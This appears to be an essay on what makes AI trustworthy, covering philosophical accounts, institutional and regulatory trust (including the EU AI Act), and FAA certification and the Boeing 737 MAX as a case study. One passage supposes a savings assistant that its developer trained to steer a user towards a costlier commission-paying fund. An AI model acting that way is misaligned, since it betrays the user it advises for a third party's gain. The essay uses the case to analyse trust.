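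Jacovi and colleagues also separate warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A doctor who trusts a model because of a clever advertisement has unwarranted trust, even if the model is accurate. The same advertisement would probably have persuaded the doctor to trust a bad model. Warranted trust can come from inspecting how a system reasons or from observing how it behaves in tests.

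### Why should fairness and transparency earn trust?

Governments and companies often describe trustworthy AI with a list of requirements. The European Commission's expert group has seven, including transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability. Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, ask why meeting such requirements should make a system worthy of trust. They distinguish *criteria*, which help people recognise trustworthy AI, from an *analysis*, which explains what makes it trustworthy. A fever, for example, can help a doctor recognise an infection but does not explain what an infection is. Purves and colleagues think a system could conceivably lack transparency or fairness and still be trustworthy.

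Simion and Kelp have a similar complaint about lists, and they use an AI system's function to explain why a requirement belongs on its list. A system that scores people's creditworthiness should be explainable, because someone refused a mortgage needs to know how to improve their score. A diagnostic system may not need to be explainable to patients, because they would understand little of the explanation. This may underestimate patients, but the same requirement can indeed matter a great deal for one system and very little for another.

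Purves and colleagues argue that existing accounts of trustworthiness are either too narrow or too broad. Some limit it to full moral agents, so no AI could sensibly be called trustworthy. Others reduce it to reliability, so it applies to any tool that works. Purves and colleagues propose an account that covers only systems that inform decisions about whether a person qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment. It would include a system that helps a bank choose whom to lend to, but not one that recommends songs.

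They also define an AI system broadly, as something spread across an institution. Such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the facts that matter morally in the decisions it informs, and publicly provides evidence of both. This could explain why the usual lists include fairness and transparency. A lender that ignores relevant differences between applicants, or acts on irrelevant ones, is treating them unfairly because it is not responding to the morally important facts, and transparency would matter because it supplies the public evidence.

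The requirement of public evidence conflicts with Kelp and Simion's account of trustworthiness. They imagine a thoroughly trustworthy person whom a prankster has surrounded with false evidence of dishonesty. This person is trustworthy even though nobody ought to trust them. By the same reasoning, an excellent model would be trustworthy even if its developer published nothing about it. Purves and colleagues would count this lack of publication against the system. Their condition suits institutions that hold power over people, since an applicant can do little with trustworthiness that nobody can see. It fits less well with the ordinary idea that evidence reveals trustworthiness rather than creating it.

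By including the institution, Purves and colleagues also move some way towards the view that trust belongs to organisations. If a loan officer notices that an applicant's income fell because of an illness and overrides the score, the officer provides the moral responsiveness, and the software may have none. Song makes this division explicit in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), arguing that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even when everyone in it means well and all the technology is reliable, which is a problem for any account that judges a system only by its individual parts.

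### Trust in an assistant and trust in its developer

AI assistants make it harder to separate trust in the system from trust in the people behind it. Manzini and colleagues, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), distinguish users' trust in the assistant from their trust in its developer, which may be a company, a group of researchers or a state. They also describe two kinds of trust. *Competence trust* is trust that the assistant can do what it is supposed to do. *Alignment trust* is trust that the assistant, its developer or both have the right motives.

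Competence trust resembles a judgement of ability in the model of Mayer and colleagues, and alignment trust is closer to a judgement of benevolence. Each kind of trust can apply to each of the two objects, so there are four separate things a user might believe. For an assistant that advises people on their savings, they could be as follows.

| | Competence trust | Alignment trust |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | It works out tax, fees and risk correctly, and it flags questions it cannot answer | It recommends what suits the user's goals and does not steer them towards products that pay someone else |
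| The developer | It tests the assistant properly, keeps the tax rules up to date and protects account details | It wants users to do well, and does not plan to profit from their mistakes or from what they disclose |

One of these kinds of trust can be justified when the others are not. A charity might sincerely want to help people in debt but release an assistant that gets the tax rules wrong. Users would then have good grounds for alignment trust in the charity but not for competence trust in the assistant.

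The opposite case is harder for users to spot. Suppose an assistant advises a woman to pay off her credit card before investing, compares pension plans for her without a mistake and warns her when a question needs an accountant. The assistant deserves competence trust. But its developer searches users' conversations for signs of financial trouble and sells those users' names to companies that offer expensive loans, so the developer does not deserve alignment trust. She could check every piece of advice and find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from what the developer does with her information. If she found out, she might sensibly keep using the assistant for calculations but tell it as little as possible about herself.

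Suppose the developer also receives a commission from certain investment funds, and has trained the assistant to prefer them whenever they are broadly suitable. The woman has $20,000 to invest for 20 years. If the money grows by 5% a year before fees, she will have about $52,100 in a fund that charges 0.1% a year and about $44,700 in one that charges 0.9%. The assistant recommends the more expensive fund. It is still skilful enough to find the cheaper one, so this is a failure of alignment that began with the developer.

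It is unclear what the right motives would be for an assistant, as distinct from its developer. If they include caring about the user, alignment trust in an assistant faces the same objection as any other account based on goodwill. A weaker reading requires only that the assistant consistently act in ways that serve the user. Users could then have alignment trust in an assistant without believing that it has feelings, and they could test the assistant by asking it the same question with and without a commission at stake. But such a test works only if someone thinks of the right question to ask.

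### Who sets the standard?

Competence at a fixed task is the easiest quality of an AI system to judge without considering its developer. A hospital that wants a model to rank its patients by risk can test whether one version does so, without showing clinicians its output during the test. Neither the hospital's standard nor the test result depends on what the developer, Epic, intended. Nguyen's example of an old rope supports the same conclusion, since a frayed rope is unsafe even if its manufacturer had good intentions.

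It is harder to leave people out when they disagree about what the system's task is. Simion and Kelp's etiological functions seem to offer a way to do so, since they come from a history of benefits and can override the designer's wishes, but that history has to include somebody who benefited. A video recommender may stay in use because viewers enjoy it, because it brings in advertising money, or both, and these histories would give it different functions. A new kind of system has no history of success, so at first its only function is the one its designers gave it, even though this is when outsiders most need a standard that the designers did not choose.

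Jacovi's contracts let the person who trusts set the standard. This works well for a hospital that knows what it wants and has the data to test for it, but badly for patients, who choose neither the contract nor the test. It also works less well for general assistants, because nobody can list in advance everything that good financial advice involves. Most users want something closer to "advise me as someone on my side would", and whether an assistant does this depends partly on what its developer rewarded during training.

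## The view that trust depends on rules and oversight

A patient cannot set the standards for a hospital's software or test whether it meets them. On the third view of where trust belongs, the patient may still have good reason to trust AI, but only if someone else with enough expertise and power sets standards for developers and hospitals, checks that they comply and punishes those that don't. The view draws on sociologists who wanted to explain how people in large societies depend on thousands of experts they will never meet.

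### From personal trust to system trust

Nobody can live without expectations about things they do not control. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, Luhmann (2000) gives the example of people on a Sunday walk, who assume that no car will leave the road and hit them. They ignore the danger because it is rare and because they do not know what else to do.

*Trust as a Social Reality* (Lewis and Weigert, 1985) summarises Luhmann's account of how trust changed as societies grew. In a small society, people mostly trust those they know, and both sides have a reason to behave well because a betrayal would hurt them both. In a large one, people often deal with strangers, so they need *system trust*, which is trust in "the functioning of bureaucratic sanctions and safeguards, especially the legal system". Someone can buy an appliance from a salesperson they have never met because the manufacturer offers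 a warranty. Two strangers can buy and sell a house because the state will enforce the contract.

The buyers in these examples do not investigate whether the courts work. System trust rests on the appearance that everything is in order, and each person trusts partly because others seem to. This saves a lot of effort, but people can go on trusting safeguards that no longer work. The trust can also collapse suddenly, which Luhmann says may happen when scientists are found to have falsified data to publish spectacular results.

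Under Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence, this attitude may be confidence rather than trust. People trust when they take a risk they could have avoided, and they partly blame themselves if things go badly. People who see no alternative have only confidence, and they blame others. Trust can turn back into confidence, for example when voters decide that voting gives them no real influence over politics. A patient who cannot refuse an AI system is in a similar position.

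In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), Anthony Giddens finds Luhmann's definition of trust too narrow. He treats trust as a type of confidence, and usually as a continuing state rather than a conscious choice. He thinks trust in modern life is often a tacit acceptance of circumstances that leave people few alternatives. Writers on public trust in AI need something like this broader definition, since the public rarely has a choice.

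### Access points and facework

Giddens uses the term *expert systems* for the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organise much of daily life. (Computer scientists use the same term for an early kind of AI program.) He goes upstairs at home without fear, although he knows little about how architects and builders make a house stand up. He has more faith in the knowledge they applied than in them as individuals. That faith rests partly on experience, because houses seldom collapse, and partly on the agencies that license machines and oversee manufacturers.

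People deal with an expert system through its representatives, at what Giddens calls *access points*. Suppose a family doctor prescribes antibiotics to a woman with a bad cough. She cannot assess the drug trials, the factory that made the pills or the doctor's training, but she can see that the doctor listens, seems unhurried and examines her chest before prescribing. The doctor's behaviour is *facework*, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for what people do to keep up the impression they give of themselves. In Giddens's theory, it reassures the patient about both the doctor and the medical knowledge behind the doctor. He suspects that the calm good cheer of an aircraft's cabin crew reassures passengers as much as safety statistics do.

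Access points are also where expert systems are most vulnerable. If the doctor is dismissive and misses pneumonia, the woman may lose faith in medicine as well as in the doctor. After a bad experience, some people can stop using the system. Giddens imagines someone who gives up on heating engineers and learns to repair her own central heating. Where leaving is impossible, he expects "resigned cynicism". A hospital therefore can't assume that patients who keep coming trust it.

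Facework can also mislead, because professionals control what the public sees. Giddens thinks they do so partly to reduce the impact of mistakes and bad luck. Patients would be less trusting if they knew about every error on the wards. His theory explains how people come to trust a system they do not understand, but a professional's reassuring manner is weak evidence that the system deserves that trust.

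AI often has no obvious access point. When the Deterioration Index scores a patient, the patient may meet the nurse who answers the alert but is unlikely to meet anyone from Epic or the FDA.

### Why the public cannot assess AI for itself

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) apply this sociology to AI. They focus on citizens who have little technical knowledge and are mostly subject to the decisions of AI systems rather than users of them. Because these people never bought the systems, their distrust puts little market pressure on developers.

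Knowles and Richards begin with a model by Ehsan Toreini and colleagues, who adapted the account of ability, benevolence and integrity to AI. In this model, a person forms a belief about whether a system is trustworthy, decides to accept the risk and then acts. What happens next strengthens or weakens the belief. Knowles and Richards suppose that this is roughly how an individual comes to trust a system, and argue that the public runs into trouble at every stage:

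- **Belief.** Judging an AI system takes knowledge of how its developers collected data, trained the model and tested it. Most people lack this knowledge, and nobody could keep up such checks on every system that affects them. People often do not know that they have encountered AI, so they cannot learn from the results either.
- **Decision.** To accept a risk, a person has to understand what it is. The public also faces a broader question, whether AI is good for society, which is unlike deciding whether to rely on a colleague for one task.
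- **Action.** Members of the public cannot usually choose whether AI affects them. Some researchers say that people in this position show "as if" trust, because they behave as they would if they trusted the system. Knowles and Richards reply that this leaves it unclear why their beliefs matter. People who cannot withdraw have also lost one way of making the other party behave better.

The argument is strongest for people subject to decisions made with AI, such as patients. People who use an AI assistant can notice some of its mistakes and switch to another. But they are in much the same position as patients regarding what the developer does with their conversations.

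Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can relate to AI only as a whole, which they call "AI-as-an-institution". They use "institution" to mean the wider regime that makes rules for the companies that develop or use AI and provides the resources to enforce those rules, not the companies themselves. Someone trusts AI in this sense if they believe that the regime leads companies to build acceptable systems and use them responsibly. If companies release untrustworthy systems, the regime has failed too.

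The institutional view avoids the dispute about whether a company can have goodwill. Ryan's example of a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears the law is not a problem for this view, because his staff can trust the law instead of him. But they then depend on the law to cover every kind of mistreatment that matters, and on a real chance that he will be caught.

### Symbols, norms and power

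Knowles and Richards use Giddens's three *structures* of an institution to describe what people would be trusting if they trusted such a regime. The table lists their questions about AI alongside examples from medicine.

| Structure | In medicine | What the public may ask about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared symbols (*signification*) | A white coat tells patients who is a doctor | What does a trustworthy system look like, and how would anyone recognise a bad one? |
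| Enforced norms (*legitimation*) | A medical board disciplines a doctor who falsifies records | Whose values guide developers, and has anyone faced a penalty for ignoring them? |
| Power to act (*domination*) | The board can take away the doctor's licence | Which laws protect people, and who is able to enforce them? |

Each structure can break down. People learn nothing from a symbol that everyone interprets differently, as when every company defines "fair" in its own way. A norm loses its legitimacy if people break it without consequences. Regulators need enough power to act, but people trust them more if other parts of the system limit that power, so that nobody has to rely on the benevolence of a few officials. The structures also have to work together. A regulator that can ban AI systems cannot do so consistently until there is some agreement about what counts as a bad one.

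Enforcement has to be visible because the public infers the rules from what it sees happen. Knowles and Richards use a version of facework developed by the management scholar Frens Kroeger, in which representatives build trust by visibly drawing on the institution's rules. The representatives of AI include companies and their staff, legislators and regulators. They build trust when they announce that they have found and withdrawn a harmful system, or explain how rigorous a certification process is, and damage it when they hide failures, certify themselves or make grand promises about what AI will do one day. The paper's examples include the US congressional hearings on Facebook, which exposed how little some legislators understood about the technology they were supposed to control.

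Knowles and Richards also think that explaining to the public how a system works would reduce trust, because it may imply that people need to understand AI to be safe from it, when the regime should already have made them safe. The argument is plausible for a patient who only wants to know that someone competent has checked the model, but less convincing for a person refused a mortgage, who has a practical use for the explanation. Knowles and Richards do want people to be able to challenge AI in court, but they argue that a record of who judged the system good enough, and why, would be more useful there than a simplified account of how it works.

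The paper's central claim is that people distrust AI because they see too little enforcement, but it does not test this. Some survey evidence supports the claim. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), an international survey found that trust in AI depended most on confidence in the organisations developing it and on whether people thought regulation adequate. But people who already like AI may also be more likely to approve of how governments regulate it.

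There is also evidence that openness can backfire. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) cites the British government's annual reports on the use of animals in laboratories, which were meant to provide transparency but seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. News of withdrawn AI systems could convince people that the regulator is doing its job, but it could also convince them that AI is dangerous.

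### Records that outsiders can audit

Laws on discrimination, product safety and data protection already cover many of the public's worries about AI. Knowles and Richards argue that these laws are hard to enforce because it is difficult to prove what an AI system has done. A model can discriminate through data that seem unrelated to race or sex, and the people it harms may never suspect it.

Their remedy is documentation that outside auditors can use to decide whether a system complies with the law. Developers already write records of a system's training data, tests and intended uses, and Richards had helped design one format for them at IBM. But companies mostly write these records voluntarily, for their own staff or for customers. Knowles and Richards reject the popular comparison with nutrition labels because they doubt that most people could use such records to make their own decisions.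 They think the public needs to know that someone qualified can examine the records and has the authority to act.

For audits to work, auditors and developers would have to agree on what evidence shows that a system is fair or safe. Knowles and Richards also propose something like case law, a collection of past decisions about particular systems that auditors could consult to treat similar systems alike. Until there are enough real decisions, people in the field could write hypothetical cases, and lawsuits would add further cases.

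Epic's sepsis model did worse in outside tests than Epic's documentation had suggested. At present each hospital has to discover that gap for itself. An auditor with access to Epic's records could ask how the company got its figures, compare them with results from other hospitals and, with enough legal power, restrict the model's use.

An audit of a model's records would miss much of what happens on a ward. Knowles and Richards point out that a system can be trustworthy despite a biased component if people compensate for the bias, and can be untrustworthy even if a component is sound. Perfect records on the Deterioration Index would not show whether a hospital had set its alert threshold badly. The records also come from the developer, so an auditor who cannot verify them is still trusting the company.

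### "Trustworthy AI" as European policy

The European Union has gone further than most governments in tying AI law to trust. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes that Article 1 of the EU's AI Act aims to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes requirements on others that it classes as high-risk.

In *The trustification of AI* (2024), Jascha Bareis of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology uses EU documents to trace how the language of trust became attached to AI. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group published its principles for trustworthy AI. A year later the Commission called trustworthiness a prerequisite for people to adopt AI, and proposed an "ecosystem of trust". Yet Bareis finds no definition of trust in the EU's regulatory framework. This is slightly circular, since AI seems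 to count as trustworthy because the EU has regulated it. He thinks the word has served more as a European selling point than as a concept.

Bareis agrees with the institutional view that users need regulators to monitor the designers, engineers, company leaders and platforms behind an AI system, because users cannot monitor them all themselves. But he questions whether regulators can be impartial when industry, security agencies and the public want different things. He cites reports that technology companies spend more than €97 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, and that most of the Commission's closed-door meetings about the Act in 2023 were with industry. In the final negotiations, companies helped reduce a proposed assessment of how general-purpose AI affects fundamental rights to a set of transparency rules. People who learn of this may reasonably wonder whose interests the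 rules protect.

Laux and colleagues object instead that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal prohibited AI whose risks were "unacceptable", and allowed high-risk systems on the market if the remaining risks were "acceptable". But whether a risk is acceptable is partly a moral question, and the proposal left much of the answer to developers, who want to sell the product. Developers of many high-risk systems could check their own compliance or pay an outside body to do it. Bareis reports that the final Act still combines self-assessment with third-party assessment.

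The proposal also judged whether a system was trustworthy at the point when it went on sale. Laux and colleagues think an institution shows that it is trustworthy over time, by monitoring its systems, explaining itself and answering for mistakes, so a label given to a product before anyone has used it cannot establish this. The proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors, but none for the people the AI makes decisions about.

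For the Act to make people trust AI, they must also trust the Act, and Laux and colleagues found little evidence about whether they will. They identified nine relevant empirical studies from 541 papers on AI, trust and the public sector, and they report that none of the nine had EU citizens as participants. The available evidence suggests that trust varies with the service. In one study, people in Japan had less initial trust in a government chatbot for questions about parenting than for questions about sorting waste. The proposed Act would have classed neither use as high-risk.

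Some scholars read the law more favourably. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (2024) considers the Act's use in digital health and argues that it connects a person's act of trusting with the response of the party they trust. On this reading, the Act can work by making developers and hospitals answer to the people who depend on them, without having to certify that a machine deserves trust. That is closer to what Knowles and Richards want, but it depends mostly on enforcement. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, notes the further criticism that the Act pays too little attention to the relationships on which trust in healthcare depends.

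### When distrust is warranted

Distrust of AI can be warranted, just as trust can, when a system's failings or an institution's record cause it. A policy that makes people trust a bad system less has succeeded, though a government that wants more people to use AI will be tempted to treat their distrust as an obstacle. Jack Stilgoe of University College London argues in the journal *Science* that more trust is not necessarily better, and Experientia summarises his article in *What does it mean to trust a technology?*

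AI systems often judge whether people are trustworthy, and they can be wrong. *Humble Machines* (2022) argues that this is partly why the public's distrust of AI is warranted. Laux and colleagues mention a Dutch system that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods and was abandoned after widespread criticism. An honest claimant there has good reason to fear such a system even if it is accurate on average. *Humble Machines* proposes that designers give as much thought to avoiding distrust of honest people as to catching dishonest ones.

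Some groups have reason to distrust official signs of trustworthiness. Laux and colleagues cite the philosopher Naomi Scheman, who argues that people can rationally distrust someone with excellent credentials if the institutions that award them have a history of bias. *Rebuilding Trust* (Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues, 2021), written by organisers of the group Queer in AI, says that researchers, companies and governments have long excluded marginalised people from developing and overseeing technology. A certificate from those institutions is weaker evidence of trustworthiness for the people they excluded than for everyone else.

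Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, apply this to the whole system of checklists and audits. They regard mistrust caused by surveillance, discrimination or exclusion as a legitimate response to injustice, even when a system meets every formal requirement. Their alternative draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. Developers would work with a community over a long period, before and after a system's release, and record whom they consulted and how those people's values affected the design.

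Knowles and Richards can accept much of this. They also think the public has good reason to distrust AI until there is real accountability, and the extra records would fit easily into their documentation. The harder problem for them is that a regime can visibly and consistently enforce rules that neglect a minority. Members of that minority would see the rules being enforced and would still be right not to trust the regime.

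### What if people distrust the regulator too?

The institutional view seems to need a regulator that people already trust, and many places don't have one. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) finds that people with little trust in national institutions tend to extend their scepticism to AI. But high trust in institutions does not guarantee trust in AI. Danes trust their public institutions a great deal, but their trust in AI is more moderate.

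*Conditional Values* (2026) cites Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar's finding that distrust of humans sometimes increases trust in AI. Someone who expects a welfare officer to be prejudiced might prefer software. But if the same welfare office buys the software and decides how to use it, the software may protect that person from prejudice less than they think.

Adding another body to supervise the regulator only raises the question of who supervises that body. One alternative is to have several institutions check one another, with none at the top. Bareis calls such arrangements "institutionalized distrust", a phrase borrowed from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. A court can overrule a regulator, and journalists can investigate both. A citizen then does not need to trust any one of them, only to think they are unlikely to all fail in the same way. This is much less reassuring if one industry influences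 them all, or if a person has had as bad an experience with the courts as with the regulator.

People might also rely on an intermediary they already trust. Laux and colleagues observe that people who cannot assess technical evidence can still judge how experts behave, such as whether they reason sensibly and accept outside review. A patients' association could hire its own specialist to read the records on a hospital's AI and report to members who would not believe the health ministry. This would require the law to open the records to people other than official auditors.

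Neither arrangement can be set up quickly, and until one exists, the institutional view implies that people who distrust AI are right to do so. Their distrust doesn't protect them, because hospitals and welfare offices keep using the software. Luhmann expected people who lack confidence in a system they cannot leave to feel alienated from it. A government that measures its success by how many people use AI would not notice this alienation, because people who feel it still need medical treatment and welfare payments.

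## Whether inspectors can judge a machine without judging its makers

The institutional view relies on inspectors who can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Sociologists have studied this ability closely in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of each new airliner before it carries passengers. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, argues that this approval, known as *type certification*, is largely a judgement about people, although it looks like a judgement about a machine.

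John Downer argues that tests of complex machines rest on judgements no rulebook can settle, and that only people who work closely with a technology can make these judgements well. In his account, regulators are not close enough, so the FAA assesses the people who build aircraft and leaves most of the assessment of the aircraft to them.

### The bird-strike test

Jet engines sometimes suck in birds, so the FAA needs to know how a new engine will perform when that happens. Engineers run the engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The FAA cannot destroy an unlimited number of expensive engines, so it tries to make each test recreate the worst possible strike, which means someone has to decide what that strike would be.

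The bird should hit the engine where it is most vulnerable. On most modern engines, the stress on the front edge of a fan blade matters most. On others, the main concern may be the stress at the blade's root, or a twist that makes one blade hit the next. A heavier or faster bird can move the weak point.

The bird's speed is also in dispute. The FAA chose 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft at takeoff and landing, when most strikes happen. Critics wanted 250 knots, the maximum allowed speed below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would make the test easier, because at 200 knots the blade is likely to take the largest slice of bird at the worst angle. The pilots' union doubted that anyone had proved this. Which speed makes the test harder depends on how a particular blade bends and breaks, and that is also contested.

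Engineers, materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists contribute to these decisions, and they have to make compromises based on limited evidence. The bird strike test is only one of many tests on an engine, which is itself one of an aircraft's many systems.

The test is still useful, because inspectors can reject an engine that breaks apart at 200 knots without settling the argument about 250 knots. But an engine that passes has survived particular birds under particular assumptions, and an inspector who only watches the test cannot tell whether those assumptions were good.

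### Knowledge that comes from doing the work

Sociologists use the term *tacit knowledge* for skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Downer thinks regulators need it to interpret their own rules. He also thinks a bigger budget would not give FAA staff this knowledge, because they would still be outside the design work.

There is good evidence that FAA staff lacked the knowledge they needed. In *Aircraft Certification*, Mead (1993) gave Congress the findings of its audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO). When the FAA certified the Boeing 747-400 in the late 1980s, its engineers did not understand the flight management system, which runs navigation and monitors other systems. They let Boeing employees approve all of it and also handed over key analyses of ten other systems, including the brakes.

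But Mead's testimony suggests some of this ignorance was avoidable. Over three years, only 1 of the 12 FAA engineers who approved aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles attended a software-related course. In one Seattle branch, the share of engineers with at least six years' certification experience at the FAA fell from 58% in 1987 to about 17% in 1993. Engineers who wanted promotion had to leave certification work.

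The FAA also had a small group of in-house experts. One of them heard from an industry source that Boeing's proposed design for the 777 left out "crack stoppers", which prevent cracks in the aircraft's skin from growing to a dangerous size. He intervened, and Boeing began to review its testing. The FAA engineer in charge had not consulted him because she believed there was no problem.

This case counts against the strongest version of Downer's argument, because a government expert judged a technical question well. It also partly supports him, because the expert learned of the problem through an industry contact rather than by inspecting the design.

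The FAA responded to the criticism. By 1996 it had defined which tasks its own staff must perform, added training courses and hired two more experts, according to the web page for GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993), which tracks the report's recommendations. A regulator can therefore narrow the gap in knowledge, though it has to keep paying to do so as the technology advances.

### Inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

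The FAA gets most of its hands-on knowledge from *designees*, employees of the manufacturer who act on the agency's behalf. Congress first authorised the practice in the 1920s. Designated engineers usually have 15 to 20 years' experience and work on the aircraft they assess. They oversee tests and check that designs comply with the rules. Under the system Downer describes, the manufacturer usually nominates and pays them, while the FAA selects, trains and supervises them.

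In 1980, according to Mead, 299 designees worked on new airliner designs, about 3 for each FAA engineer or test pilot doing the same work. By 1992 there were 1,287 designees and 117 FAA staff, a ratio of 11 to 1. Downer reports ratios above 30 to 1 in some of the sections that handled the most complex systems. FAA staff estimated that they had delegated 70% to 75% of certification activities in the early 1980s. For the 747-400, the figure was 95%.

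The obvious objection is that designees have a conflict of interest. Ralph Nader and Wesley Smith complained in a book on airline safety that the FAA believed in an "honor system". According to several official reviews, however, manufacturers also want safe aircraft because they lose sales after crashes. After a string of DC-10 accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, for example, airlines cancelled their options to buy the plane and few bought its successor. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing.

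Downer finds this answer credible but incomplete. A company may stake its future on a new aircraft, and failing certification can be very expensive. Engineers are also unlikely to be the most impartial judges of systems they helped build. The FAA would be unnecessary if self-interest were enough to keep aircraft safe.

### What the regulator can still judge

Downer argues that the FAA practises *second-order regulation*. It cannot check most technical claims, but it can check the people who make them. In 1998 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, similarly recommended that the FAA examine the "technical qualifications and integrity of design organizations" instead of looking for problems in specific designs. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the FAA would be judging manufacturers' ability and integrity.

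To do this, FAA staff need to know enough to hold a serious conversation with aircraft designers, but they don't need to be able to design an aircraft. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this kind of knowledge *interactional expertise*. Through years of negotiation with manufacturers, FAA staff hear gossip about which engineers are careful and which designs worry their colleagues. Regulators elsewhere work similarly. One at Britain's Ministry of Defence said that a single organisation could contain groups fit for safety-critical work and others "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine". A regulator in the oil industry described asking contractors to consult the regulator before replacing key people.

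Relying on insiders has drawbacks, because they also decide what counts as safety. Aviation specialists mostly measure it by how rarely aircraft crash. Campaigners for measures that help passengers survive crashes, such as smoke hoods or backward-facing seats, have made little progress, although the impact itself is survivable in about 80% of US airline accidents.

Downer also criticises the FAA for encouraging the public to think that it tests aircraft objectively. Few passengers could follow a debate about fan blades, but passengers could reasonably discuss whether manufacturers' interests match their own. They are less likely to do so if they don't know how much the FAA relies on manufacturers.

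### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The fullest account of that approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it from some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

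The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS could push the nose down by moving part of the tail, without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The FAA had let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, so the pilots had not learned about it there.

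Boeing expected pilots to cope with any malfunction. Federal guidance assumed that they would respond to this kind of problem within four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots about it, and the rules did not require it to.

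By this time the FAA called its designees *authorised representatives*. The committee described four occasions when representatives at Boeing knew something important and apparently did not pass it on.

| What happened at Boeing | What the representatives did |
|---|---|
| The test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in 2012 | At least four knew; the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
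| In 2013, staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | One agreed to the plan; the committee had no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
| In 2016, questions arose about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS | One raised these concerns with colleagues, who discounted them, but did not tell the FAA |
| In 2017, Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet | One agreed to delay the repair until 2020 and did not tell the FAA |

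Not all of this broke FAA rules, and the representatives were under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. Southwest Airlines had ordered 200 MAXs, and Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous model.

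### Was trust the mistake?

The MAX is strong evidence against one of Downer's claims. He thought that if important people had serious doubts about a design, the FAA would probably notice through its constant contact with engineers. A representative at Boeing had such doubts, but they did not reach the FAA. Boeing's interest in avoiding crashes also did not lead it to fix the problem, even though the crashes cost it far more than the discount for Southwest would have.

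But the FAA was not doing second-order regulation well. It had reorganised its designee programme in 2005, giving more authority to units inside manufacturers. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the change had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving the individuals who did its work. This was a serious problem because a regulator that judges aircraft by judging people needs to know those people well. The inspector general also found that the FAA's oversight often picked up minor matters such as paperwork errors.

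The FAA also had reasons to trust Boeing less. By 2015 it was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against the company, many of them over known problems Boeing had failed to correct. The settlement barred the two most senior people in Boeing's certification unit from advocating for the company. Yet the FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the House committee.

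These facts suggest that the FAA trusted Boeing badly, not that judging makers is always a mistake. They also show that choosing honest, competent people is not enough. The representative who raised concerns in 2016 had identified the right problem, but representatives had no duty to tell the FAA and no protection if they did.

Better technical inspection might have prevented the crashes, because the reliance on one sensor was not a subtle flaw. A representative had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and an FAA engineer with an accurate description of the system might well have asked the same thing. But in March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds, and within hours asked the FAA to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

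Inspectors can judge only what they know about a machine, so technical inspection also depends on the maker's candour, as does the work of outside evaluators at AI companies. It depends on the regulator's independence too, because having more experts does not help if their managers overrule them. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including in a dispute about the MAX's rudder cables.

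### How much authority Boeing has regained

After the crashes, the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue *airworthiness certificates* for the MAX. Each new aircraft needs this certificate before delivery to confirm that it is safe to operate. In 2022 the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates for the 787 because of production quality problems. In January 2024, a door plug, which fills an unused doorway, blew out of a MAX in flight. The FAA responded by limiting production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026).

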